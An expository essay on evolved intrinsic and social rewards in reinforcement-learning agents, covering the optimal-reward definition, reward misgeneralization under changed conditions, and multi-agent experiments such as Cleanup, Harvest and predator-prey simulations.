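# Do evolved social rewards still serve fitness when conditions change?

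## Background: evolved rewards and the fitness they stand in for

An evolved reward is something a learning animal or program finds rewarding because its ancestors left more copies of themselves by pursuing it. Animals inherit a liking for sweet food, for example, and each learns where to find some. Social rewards may have a similar history. Pleasure in another's gain could have spread because those who felt it did better with the partners and payoffs they had at the time. When partners or payoffs change, the same reward may leave those who inherit it worse off.

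Evolution and learning produce this kind of behaviour at different speeds. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes evolution as setting what an individual finds rewarding over generations, and learning as adjusting behaviour within one lifetime to get more of that reward. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) points out that nature supplies organisms with no reward function, so evolution must have produced their preferences. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) surveys software that reproduces this arrangement as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent interacts with a task. In the outer loop, a program scores each candidate on that task, keeps the better ones and makes varied copies of them.

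The inner loop is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward over time. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment or game. Intrinsic reward is computed by the agent itself, which learns from it in addition to extrinsic reward or instead of it. Fitness is what selection acts on. In nature it is measured in offspring, and in a simulation it is the score the program uses to choose which candidates to copy.

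In a social dilemma, each individual gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate than if none do. For example, four flatmates who share a kitchen can each spend an hour cleaning it, which saves every flatmate, including the cleaner, 30 minutes. A flatmate who skips the cleaning is 30 minutes better off, whatever the others do. Yet if all four clean, each ends up 60 minutes ahead, while if nobody cleans, nobody gains anything.

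A social preference is a reward that depends on what others receive as well as on one's own payoff. If one flatmate has such a preference and values each minute the others gain at 0.4 of a minute of their own, cleaning is worth −30 + 0.4 × 90 = +6, and the flatmate cleans. Whether the preference gains the flatmate time overall depends on the other three. If they stay for years and clean in return, the flatmate can gain a lot of time, but if they never clean, the flatmate loses 30 minutes with each cleaning. Selection could favour such a preference in the first household and remove it in the second. Wang and colleagues have evolved altruistic motivations in populations of simulated learners, but the basic theory came earlier and concerns a single agent.

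### The optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the relation between reward and fitness precise. Their optimal reward is the one that maximizes the expected fitness, over a distribution of environments, of an agent that learns from it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same idea, wrote the definition as a formula:

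$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \left[ F(h) \right]$$

- $A$ is the agent, including its learning method and the limits of what it can perceive.
- $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of rewards the agent could have, $r_A$ is one of them, and $r_A^*$ is the best.
- $P$ is the distribution of environments, and $E$ is one environment drawn from it.
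- $h$ is the history of one lifetime, everything that happens while agent $A$ learns from $r_A$ in $E$. The angle brackets stand for that interaction.
- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime, a single number.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over environments and then over the lifetimes that chance could produce in each.

To apply the formula, researchers pick a reward, draw an environment, let the agent live and learn there, and measure its fitness at the end. They repeat this over many environments and average the results. They then do the same for every other reward and keep the one with the highest average. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) still used the method in this plain form, scoring 312,130 reward functions in each of two sets of simulated environments and averaging 300 lifetimes for each reward.

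The distribution $P$ and the fitness measure $F$ together describe the selection environment, the conditions under which the candidates' fitness was evaluated. The best reward is defined for those conditions and for the learner $A$. The definition doesn't guarantee that this reward will do well under a different $P$ or with a different $A$.

### Hungry and thirsty

The first experiment of Singh and colleagues shows that the best reward for an agent can differ from the fitness it gains at each step. The agent lives in a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations vary between environments but stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one unit of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns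 with probability 0.1 at each step. To eat regularly, the agent therefore has to keep going back to the water.

The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one looked like this:

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
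| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Neither state in the first two rows adds fitness, but the best reward makes being hungry and thirsty 0.04 worse than being hungry alone. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst this way, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 within a fairly narrow range. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst for far more of their lives, but made relieving thirst so attractive that the agents ate too seldom.

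Rewarding behavior that yields no fitness itself can still increase fitness by helping an agent learn. The benefit of a trip to the water comes only later, at the food, and a learner with a limited life may be slow to connect the two. A small penalty for thirst gives it an immediate reason to drink. Singh and colleagues argue that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough given sufficient time, a stable environment and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy. Real learners lack some of these. Sorg, Singh and Lewis build on this point in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, arguing that a well-chosen internal reward can make up for an agent's limits.

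An agent rewarded only for eating can eat far less than one that is also rewarded for trying new things. In a second environment, Singh and colleagues gave an agent a foraging task with three corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The agent could not see the worm until it reached it, and whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. When rewarded only for eating, the agent ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It got stuck because its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found some before. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward, which put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the agent had not done recently, it ate about 409.

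Avoiding thirst and trying neglected actions are fitness proxies, things an agent pursues for their own sake that correlated with fitness in the selection environment. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree, in how directly the rewarded thing leads to evolutionary success. A concern for others' payoffs could be another such proxy. If a flatmate learns too short-sightedly to notice that the others repay cleaning over the following months, a direct liking for their gains could still motivate the flatmate to clean, playing the same role as the thirst penalty in the grid. So far this is only an analogy, because neither experiment included a second agent. The experiments also didn't test the winning reward in a world outside the distribution used to select it.

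### When an evolved reward misgeneralizes

Write $J(r, P)$ for the expected fitness of the agent when it learns from reward $r$ in conditions $P$, and $P'$ for the new conditions. The fitness that the evolved reward $r_A^*$ loses there is

$$L = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} J(r, P') \; - \; J(r_A^*, P')$$

the shortfall from the best reward for the new conditions. The evolved reward misgeneralizes when $L$ is substantial and the agent is still competent at getting its own reward. Both halves are necessary. An agent that wanders about the new environment, gaining neither reward nor fitness, has just failed to learn. One that collects nearly all the reward on offer while its fitness drops has learned well from a reward that no longer fits.

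The comparison with the best reward for $P'$ also matters because new conditions may be harsher for everybody. A fall in fitness from 100 to 40 does not count against an evolved reward if the best alternative would reach only 42. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related measure called regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible policy. Regret is too strict a standard for rewards, because a short-lived learner may never reach the best policy whatever it finds rewarding.

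In a hypothetical, much larger world, thirst no longer blocks eating and each new meal is 60 steps from the last. Under the published values of the hungry-thirsty reward, an agent that walks from meal to meal would receive 1.0 for each meal and −0.05 on each of the other 59 steps, an average of about −0.03 a step. An agent that stays beside the water and drinks whenever thirst returns would receive −0.01 on about ten of every eleven steps and −0.05 on the other, an average of about −0.014 a step. Staying by the water earns more reward, so a competent learner would do that and never eat. Over 75,000 steps, it would miss about 1,250 meals and have zero fitness.

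This larger world is a distinguishing condition, where pursuing the proxy and pursuing fitness require different behaviour. The term comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who define it for training goals. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin $C$, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable result on the true goal. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to the same behaviour until someone moves the cheese. Experimenters have produced this type of failure, called goal misgeneralization, in trained agents.

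With fitness as the true goal, the definition also explains how a fragile reward can survive selection. When the proxy and fitness call for the same behaviour, candidates that pursue either one behave the same way and score equally, so selection doesn't favour either. Distinguishing conditions would separate them, but if those are rare in the selection environment, pursuing the proxy lowers average fitness very little.

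### Moving the reward or moving the behaviour

Researchers can test either a learned behaviour or an evolved reward in new conditions. In a policy transfer test, they fix the learned behaviour and measure how well it performs there without further learning. In a reward transfer test, they fix the evolved reward, let a new agent learn from it in the new conditions, and measure that agent's fitness.

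The policy transfer test and the reward transfer test can give very different results. In a smaller change to the hungry-thirsty world, the food and water stay where they were, but thirst no longer blocks eating. An agent with the old policy keeps going to the water for no benefit, so the policy transfer test shows a loss. A new agent with the old reward gets 1.0 for eating while thirsty, the maximum reward, so its best course is to stay at the food and eat, which is also best for fitness. The reward transfer test should show little or no loss. Poor results from a transferred policy are therefore weak evidence against the reward behind it. Conversely, an old policy may suit the new conditions for a while, until further learning from the same reward makes it worse.

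Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a frozen reward found by search to train new agents on a puzzle the search had never used. These agents learned better than agents trained with the task reward alone, but they solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents trained with a hand-designed reward that included events specific to the puzzle solved it in all 20. So a reward can help in new conditions and still fall well short of the best one for them.

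Single-agent tests cannot fully capture social rewards because other agents are part of each agent's environment, and conditions can change simply because those agents behave differently. Abrantes and colleagues call a reward aligned with evolution when maximizing it leads to maximizing fitness. They point out that once all the agents in a population learn and evolve, the aligned reward keeps shifting, with no clear fixed point.

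Three changes matter most here. First, the payoffs may change. If an hour's cleaning saves each flatmate only 20 minutes, the weight of 0.4 makes cleaning worth −40 + 0.4 × 60 = −16, and the short-sighted flatmate stops, although each of the four would still come out 20 minutes ahead if they all cleaned. Second, the group may grow. With ten flatmates and the original saving of 30 minutes each, the same weight makes cleaning worth +78, however few of the nine others ever return the favour. Third, the partners may change. If they are guests who leave in the morning instead of flatmates who will be there next year, the flatmate still cleans up after them and loses 30 minutes.

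On one view, an evolved social reward is a proxy for fitness, suited to the payoffs, groups and partners it evolved with, and agents who keep pursuing it in other conditions will lose fitness. The opposing view is that evolved social preferences still serve fitness when conditions change, because learners can find new behaviour that suits the new conditions while still caring about the same things.

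## How social rewards have been evolved in learning agents

Both views concern rewards that selection produced, so how and under which conditions selection produced them matters. The experiment closest to the question is in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019). It used a population of 50 learning agents that played in groups of five. Selection acted on the part of each agent's reward that depended on how many points the players were getting.

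### Cleanup and Harvest

In Cleanup, agents earn one point for each apple they collect from a field. Waste gradually builds up in an aquifer some distance away, which slows apple growth and stops it entirely past a critical level. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with no apples growing, so at least one agent has to leave the field and clean the aquifer. Cleaning earns no points, and any agent can collect the apples that grow as a result.

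In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples are left nearby, and they stop growing back where an area is bare. An agent does best in the short run by picking as fast as it can, but when all five agents do this, they strip the field and collect less in total. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which lowers its own score by 1 point and the other agent's by 50.

The learning method discounted future points by 1% a step, so an apple 300 steps away was worth about 5% of an apple now. The later loss from picking the last apple in an area therefore had very little effect on agents that learned only from their own points. An intrinsic reward could give them a more immediate reason to clean or to leave apples unpicked, as the thirst penalty gave agents a reason to drink.

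### The inherited reward

Each agent learned from the sum of its extrinsic reward and an intrinsic reward, which a small neural network computed at every step:

$$r_i = r_i^E + u_i(\mathbf{f}_i), \qquad u_i(\mathbf{f}_i) = \mathbf{v}^{T}\,\sigma\!\left(\mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

- $r_i^E$ is the points agent $i$ gets from the game, and $u_i$ is its intrinsic reward.
- $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number always first.
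- $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the inherited parameters, 14 numbers in all. They connect the five inputs to two hidden units and the two hidden units to the output.
- $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero.

The number for each player $j$ is a fading record of the points that player has received recently:

$$e_j^t = \eta\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^{E,t}, \qquad \eta = 0.975$$

At each step $t$, the old record shrinks by 2.5% and the new points are added. An apple counts half as much after 27 steps and about 8% as much after 100. The record is needed because players rarely collect apples at the same moment, so the agent would learn little about who is doing well by comparing their points at a single step.

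For example, suppose four agents each pick an apple every ten steps while the fifth cleans. Each picker's record settles at around 4, so the four records add up to around 16. If the fifth agent's reward network added 0.01 for each of these 16 units, the agent would get 0.16 a step from the others' apples. If it picked apples at the same rate as the others, it would get only 0.1 a step from its own apples. If the aquifer filled with waste again, the agent would lose most of both rewards.

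Selection ignored this intrinsic reward. The program scored each candidate by its points per episode, smoothed over many episodes:

$$F_i^n = (1-\nu)\,F_i^{n-1} + \nu R_i^n, \qquad \nu = 0.001$$

Here $R_i^n$ is the total number of points in episode $n$, after fines, and $F_i^n$ is the fitness score. Each episode moves the score by only a thousandth of the difference, so one lucky episode has little effect. When the program copied a higher-scoring candidate, it could randomly change the reward parameters in steps of 0.1. It also copied learned policies, so agents, unlike newborn animals, did not have to learn from scratch.

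### Whose fitness counts, and who plays with whom

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of selecting the reward network. In the first, every agent had its own reward network, and the program chose the five players of each match at random. The second kept individual networks but matched players assortatively, so that cooperators mostly played with cooperators. In the third, the program drew one reward network from a separate population, gave it to all five players, and scored it on their combined points. The baseline agents had no reward network.

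| Arrangement | Fitness of the reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward network, random matching | – | about 0 | about 400 |
| Individual networks, random matching | the agent's own points | no better than baseline | moderately better |
| Individual networks, assortative matching | the agent's own points | very high | very high |
| Shared network, random matching | the whole group's points | about as high as with assortative matching | about as high as with assortative matching |

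The baseline scores are points per episode for the whole group. In Harvest, five agents together score 400 if they all pick as fast as they can.

Individual reward networks failed under random matching because generosity helped competing agents. If a mutation makes one agent find other players' gains rewarding, that agent may start to clean. Its four partners then collect the apples, score higher and get copied, while the cleaner's reward network disappears from the population. Wang and colleagues report that reward networks selected in this way tended to become selfish.

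Assortative matching changes who gets the apples by grouping agents of similar rank. In Cleanup, the program ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning in their last episode. Cleaners therefore ate apples that other cleaners had made possible, while agents that never cleaned ended up together in a field without apples. In Harvest, the program ranked agents by how far their points fell below the average. Without a reward network, assortatively matched agents did no better than the baseline, probably because they still learned only from their own apples and so had little reason to start cleaning.

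With a shared network, a generous agent never meets a partner with a more selfish reward. The program compares the groups' totals, and groups whose reward leads them to clean collect more. The shared network worked as well as an inequity-averse reward that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand. It also didn't require ranking agents by cooperativeness, which agents in most such games cannot reliably observe.

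Later accounts have simplified this result. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), altruistic motivations did not evolve when fitness depended only on individual rewards, but could evolve when the fitness of group members was coupled. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) attributes the cooperation specifically to group selection. Neither account fits the assortative arrangement, in which cooperation emerged even though each agent's fitness was its own score. Individual selection can favour a social reward if agents that have it mostly meet each other.

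It can also do so when the same two partners keep meeting. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018) presents a mathematical model of learners who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by $c$ and raises its partner's by a larger amount, $b$. Each player inherits four numbers, which set how rewarding it finds mutual cooperation, cooperating alone, defecting alone and mutual defection. The player learns from these numbers, but its fitness depends on the real payoffs.

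Rewards that made mutual cooperation pleasant and being exploited unpleasant tended to be evolutionarily stable, meaning a rare alternative could not displace them. Selfish rewards that always led to defection also did well, while purely other-regarding rewards evolved only under special combinations of parameters. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) found that selfish learning is unstable in most classical two-player repeated games.

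A conditionally cooperative reward protects against exploitation in a way that a plain liking for others' gains does not, because an agent that finds exploitation unpleasant can learn to stop cooperating with a defector. However, Dridi and Akçay's learners keep one partner for life and play one unchanging game, so they have time to learn how that partner behaves. The model doesn't show how the same reward would perform if partners left after a single round.

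### What evolved, and what stayed fixed

The evolved rewards differed between Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, one of the shared network's two output weights ended up close to zero, so the reward depended almost entirely on a single hidden unit. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple reward that an agent receives when other agents are rewarded. In Harvest, both output weights grew large, with opposite signs. They suggest that agents there needed a more complex reward to keep others from overexploiting the apples. They inferred these interpretations from the final weights and report no experiment that altered the weights to see how behaviour changed.

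When the reward network received each player's expected future points instead of its recent points, groups with a shared network still beat the baseline, but they generally did worse and were less stable than with recent points. Wang and colleagues think this is because agents have to learn good predictions before such a reward becomes useful. The usefulness of a social reward can therefore depend on the learner as well as the game, as it does in the definition of the optimal reward.

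How well the reward served fitness also depends on whose fitness one counts. Groups in Cleanup tended to share their points less equally than groups in Harvest, even when they collected a lot, which makes sense if some agents spend more time cleaning. Selection on the group's total can favor a reward that leaves such an agent with few points of its own. That reward could be a handicap if the agent had to compete on its own score, even with the same game, payoffs and group size.

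Most conditions stayed constant during selection. Every match had five players, and each shared reward evolved in a single game. The program drew new players for every match, so a shared reward network was paired with varying policies. Wang and colleagues argue that this forced the reward to work with a wide range of policies. But all five players in a match had the same reward network, so selection never favoured a reward for coping with selfish partners. Du and colleagues say that agents who meet strangers need to cooperate with like-minded partners and also resist exploitation. Sharing a reward network selected for cooperation with like-minded partners but gave agents little reason to learn to resist exploitation.

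The reward network is built for a group of five, with one input for each player. Wang and colleagues found that the weights on these inputs took arbitrary positive values. Selection put little pressure on the individual weights because the program chose the other players at random. A researcher using the network in a group of ten could add the extra five players' records, which would roughly double the social part of the reward, or average all the records, which would keep it about the same size. These choices could produce different behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show which one counts as the same reward.

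Wang and colleagues do not report testing an evolved reward in the game it did not evolve in, in another group size or among partners with other rewards. No later study seems to have done so either, though one may exist. One fairly simple test would be to give the shared reward from Cleanup to five untrained agents in Harvest and compare their points with those of five untrained agents that learn from the Harvest reward. If Wang and colleagues interpret the weights correctly, the Cleanup reward would make other agents' apples rewarding even when those agents were stripping the field. It is unclear whether the new agents would learn to strip it too.

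### Social rewards shaped by birth and death

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025, revised 2026) describes a simulation that is closer to natural evolution, in which no program calculates a score and decides whom to copy. Prey and predators move around a square world, and their energy determines whether they survive and reproduce. Prey gain one unit of energy from each piece of food, and predators get 60% of the energy of the prey they eat. Both use energy to live and move, and they die when it runs out or, with some probability, earlier. Prey need about 20 to 30 units to reproduce, while predators need 240 to 260.

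Each individual inherits four weights from its single parent, with random mutations. They define its reward at each step:

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\, n + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}} \frac{\lVert f \rVert}{F} + 0.1\, w_{\text{prey}}\, s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\, w_{\text{pred}}\, s_{\text{pred}}$$

- $n$ is the number of items eaten at that step.
- $\lVert f \rVert / F$ is the force of the individual's movement as a share of the maximum. Unlike in the last formula, $F$ here is a force and has nothing to do with fitness.
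- $s_{\text{prey}}$ and $s_{\text{pred}}$ measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 when none is in range to 1 on contact.

A prey individual with a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ gets a negative reward from seeing a predator, which is something like fear. One with a positive $w_{\text{prey}}$ is rewarded for being near other prey. Kanagawa and Doya call this a social reward, but it isn't a social preference, because the reward is the same whether the neighbour is feeding or starving.

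Newborns inherit only the reward weights. Each starts with a randomly initialized neural network and must learn to move, feed and escape during its own life. Selection therefore favors rewards that work for agents learning from scratch, whereas in Cleanup and Harvest it could also build on policies that agents had already learned. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps, or about 500 generations of prey.

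Conditions also kept changing during a run. Predators multiplied when prey were plentiful, ate many of them and then declined. Each cycle took about a million steps, or close to 50 prey generations, so a lineage had to survive periods with many predators and periods with few. In this respect, conditions varied more than in Wang's games, although the rules of the world stayed the same.

### Predators, food and chance

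Kanagawa and Doya changed the predators' hunting ability by giving them smaller or larger mouths, and changed how quickly food reappeared. In another version they removed the predators and put in stationary pitfalls that cost an individual 10 units of energy. The evolved rewards of the prey shifted as follows:

| Change in conditions | Reward for being near other prey | Reward for being near the danger |
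|---|---|---|
| Predators with larger mouths | more positive | more negative |
| Less food | more often negative | little change |
| More food | less often negative | positive in most prey |
| Pitfalls in place of predators | negative in every reported run | positive in every reported run |

The social reward rose when predators were stronger and fell when food was scarce, even though both changes made life harder for prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that when there is little to eat, searching alone matters more than protection in a group. Less food also reduced the average number of predators from about 23 to about 18, which may be why fear didn't increase.

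The agents' evolved liking for pitfalls is a good example of a fitness proxy. Food tended to accumulate around the pitfalls, and some individuals survived three or four falls. Approaching a pitfall was dangerous but led to food often enough for a positive reward to evolve. If food no longer collected there, the same reward would draw newborns towards danger without leading them to food.

Chance also affected which rewards evolved. Five runs under the default conditions differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a simulation's chance events. In most of them, prey evolved a positive reward for being near other prey. In two, prey also evolved to find predators rewarding. Both of these runs produced a strongly positive social reward, and Kanagawa and Doya propose that living in groups had made it less necessary for prey to avoid predators individually.

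Both ways of life appeared in another run, where the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. Prey in the first lineage mostly had a positive reward for predators and stayed in larger groups. Prey in the second were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two lineages coexisted until the solitary, more fearful one overtook the other between 8 and 9 million steps.

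These comparisons leave out runs that ended in extinction. Kanagawa and Doya used five of six runs with less food and five of 13 with more food. The results therefore describe rewards in worlds where both species survived, and they underrepresent rewards that wiped out a population.

In the one extinction described, large-mouthed predators had evolved high reward weights for eating prey and for being near them. The number of prey then suddenly fell, and after 2 million steps the predators died out. In another run with large mouths, the predator population rose markedly when the same two weights were positive. A strong appetite can thus help predators while there is enough prey but contribute to their extinction when there isn't. The prey's average reward for being near predators also fell sharply around the time of the extinction, which suggests that many of the prey most attracted to predators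 were eaten. This is about the closest the simulation comes to showing an evolved reward fail when conditions change. But it is a single run, and the rewards involved are an appetite and an attraction to predators, so we can learn little from it about concern for others.

### Why different rewards are only indirect evidence

It is tempting to conclude that a reward from one world would fail in the other. If Cleanup produces a simple reward and Harvest a complex one, or if weak predators produce less sociable prey than strong ones, each reward seems to fit only its own conditions. But the experiments observed each reward only in the conditions where it evolved. Let $r_1$ be the reward that evolved in conditions $P_1$, and $r_2$ the one that evolved in $P_2$. If $r_2$ is close to the best reward for $P_2$, moving $r_1$ there costs about

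$$J(r_2, P_2) - J(r_1, P_2)$$

in fitness. The experiments give information about the first term and none about the second.

The difference in fitness could be small even if the two rewards look very different. In a stable population, each prey individual leaves one surviving offspring on average. Suppose prey that evolved under weak predators were moved to a world with strong ones, and their newborns, learning there from the old reward, left 0.98 surviving offspring each. Selection would replace the old reward over hundreds of generations, but for any one individual it would be nearly as good as the reward that evolved under strong predators. If they left 0.5 each, their numbers would halve every generation. The differences between rewards that Kanagawa and Doya found are compatible with either result.

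In Kanagawa and Doya's runs, rewards diverged between random seeds under the same conditions, so a difference in rewards does not require a difference in conditions. Two lineages with contrasting rewards also coexisted for a long time, which would be hard to explain if one had been much less fit throughout. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward can have an advantage when it contrasts with the majority's. If they are right, how well a reward does depends partly on how common it is, and a transfer test would have to specify whether one newcomer or the whole population received it.

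A much simpler game shows how little selection may tell about a reward's performance elsewhere. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021), an agent learned to control one paddle in the video game Pong. Its reward at each moment was 0 or 1, depending on whether the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles or behind the agent's own paddle. This allowed eight different rewards. The researchers selected among them for three separate goals: winning points, losing points and keeping rallies going, which they called cooperation. They also trained an agent on each of the eight rewards without eliminating any. The averages over eight test periods of 100,000 steps include these:

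| The agent got a reward while the ball was | Steps per rally | Points won |
|---|---|---|
| Between the paddles | 187.3 | 86 |
| Between the paddles or behind the opponent | 187.3 | 180 |
| Behind the opponent only | 122.2 | 337 |
| (Random play, no learning) | 95.6 | 64 |

The first two rewards are equally good at producing long rallies, so selection for cooperation would favor almost neither over the other. If the goal became winning, the second would earn more than twice as many points as the first. Two rewards with the same fitness in one setting can therefore have very different value in another. However, the comparison changes the goal but not the game, and only one agent learns, so it doesn't test a social reward under new conditions.

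The Cleanup reward that evolved in Wang's experiment may therefore be one of several that would have done equally well in that game. Perhaps only some of them would also work in Harvest, in larger groups or among selfish partners.

### Rewarding fitness itself

If the trouble comes from rewarding agents for something that merely accompanies fitness, one could try to reward them for fitness directly. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, propose a reward of this type. They give each agent a genotype, a short list of numbers standing for its genes, and define its reward as

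$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h(g_i, g_j)\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own payoff and $h(g_i, g_j)$ is the proportion of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common. Biologists call the underlying idea inclusive fitness: helping a relative can spread an individual's genes, because the relative carries many of the same ones.

In a prisoner's dilemma with cost $c$ and benefit $b$, an agent with this reward does better to cooperate whenever $hb > c$. This condition is Hamilton's rule for when selection favours helping relatives. Two agents that share three of four genes have $h = 0.75$. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, the agent's net reward for cooperating is $-1 + 0.75 \times 2 = +0.5$. If the benefit drops to 1.2, the net reward is −0.1, and the agent should defect. The agent's best choice therefore changes when helping stops benefiting its genes, even if selection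 has not changed the reward function.

Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward with simple learners on networks. In the first experiment, 64 agents with different genotypes could recognize individual opponents but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents that were genetically similar enough to them and to defect against the rest, and the threshold matched Hamilton's rule. With ordinary payoffs as the reward, they all defected. Agents in the second experiment could not tell opponents apart, so each used one strategy against everyone. More of them cooperated when they mostly met relatives and when the benefit of cooperation was large compared with its cost.

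These experiments could not reveal a gap between reward and fitness, because the researchers treated the game's payoffs as fitness. In a richer world, researchers have to choose how to measure fitness. Rosseau and colleagues propose three measures, which they have not yet tested. At each step, an agent could receive a reward for every distinct genotype still alive, for births minus deaths, or for every living individual, in each case weighted by genetic similarity. In a stable population of 100 identical copies, an agent would receive 1 per step under the first measure, 0 under the second and 100 under the third. An agent could therefore learn different behaviour depending on which measure its designer chose.

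The third candidate matches the reward that Abrantes and colleagues tested in earlier work, in a world where agents gather food, fight and reproduce. At first the agents learned that attacking others was always worthwhile. Later they became better at finding food and began to reproduce, and violence within families declined as they came to recognize their kin. In the last stage, they learned to sacrifice their lives for their family's future. Their behaviour towards others changed a great deal even though the definition of the reward stayed the same.

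But learning from such a reward is difficult. Rosseau and colleagues point out that in a richer world an agent can no longer match a reward with one clear cause, since an action may affect events much later and far away. A short-lived learner may never discover that sparing a relative today leads to more descendants in the distant future. A proxy such as the thirst penalty can make up for this kind of delay.

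## The view that evolved social rewards fail outside the conditions that selected them

The argument that evolved social rewards fail in new conditions starts from the delay between behaviour and reproduction. Offspring arrive too late, and are too few, for an animal to learn from them which of its habits work, so selection favours rewards for things that come sooner, such as food or a companion's good fortune. The animal will keep spending effort on these after they stop leading to offspring.

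### Why selection rewards nearer things

Economists use the word utility for whatever a person's choices maximize, and some have asked why people get utility from anything besides descendants. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) treats natural selection like an employer who sets a worker's pay and leaves the worker to decide what to do. In this model, selection sets the utility function and the individual chooses the action, but each has only part of the information about which action is best. One implication is that people will sacrifice offspring for other goods.

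Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considered individuals who choose between options without knowing the odds. He showed that a suitable utility function lets them adapt quickly to whatever the odds turn out to be. For example, an individual has to learn by experience which local foods are best, and a handful of children is too small a sample to learn from. A liking for certain nutrients gives it feedback at every meal. In Robson's account, such a liking helps an animal cope with unfamiliar surroundings. It would fail only if those nutrients no longer helped the animal produce offspring.

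Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, worked out how strongly selection should reward an action. In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. Accepting leads to success with probability $p$ and rejecting with probability $q$, where success could mean living long enough to reproduce. The agent sees only noisy signals of $p$ and $q$, and it may misread them. Write $\Delta$ for the true difference $p - q$, and $\delta$ for the agent's estimate of it. The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and $y$ from the act of accepting, so it accepts whenever $y + \delta > 0$. The value of $y$ that maximizes fitness satisfies

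$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

The best reward makes the agent indifferent between accepting and rejecting at the estimate where the two are, on average, equally good. The reward corrects a mistake in how the agent reads its signals, and its size depends on that mistake, so an agent that reads its signals correctly needs no reward for the action.

The same formula can describe sharing food with a neighbour. Suppose agents underrate sharing, so that the true difference averages $0.1 + 0.5\,\delta$. When an agent estimates that sharing lowers its chance of success by 0.2, sharing makes no difference on average, so the best reward for sharing is 0.2. Suppose neighbours then start moving away before they return the favour, and the true difference falls to $-0.1 + 0.5\,\delta$. An agent that expects sharing to make no difference will still share, because $0.2 + 0 > 0$, and will lower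 its chance of success by 0.1. The best reward would now be −0.2, a mild dislike of sharing.

The old reward can also become a handicap when the agent's estimates improve. If they became correct, the best reward for sharing would be zero. An agent that kept the reward of 0.2 would share even when it knew that sharing lowered its chance of success by as much as 0.2.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that mutations can easily make an animal like something slightly more or less, but that building in an understanding of why it matters is vastly harder. They mention that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and that the figure varies with age and health. A stronger or weaker sex drive can evolve without any animal knowing these odds, which would help explain why evolution didn't simply give animals better knowledge.

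Samuelson and Swinkels also expect agents to make different mistakes in different settings, so a reward that corrects the mistakes in one setting will do worse in another. Selection can partly adjust for this when a reliable cue distinguishes the settings. In their example, the sight of an uneaten steak lowers an agent's utility, which pushes it to eat food at hand without also pushing it to go on dangerous hunts. Selection can make such an adjustment only for settings that occurred often enough, so it could not have made one for a kind of partner that no ancestor met.

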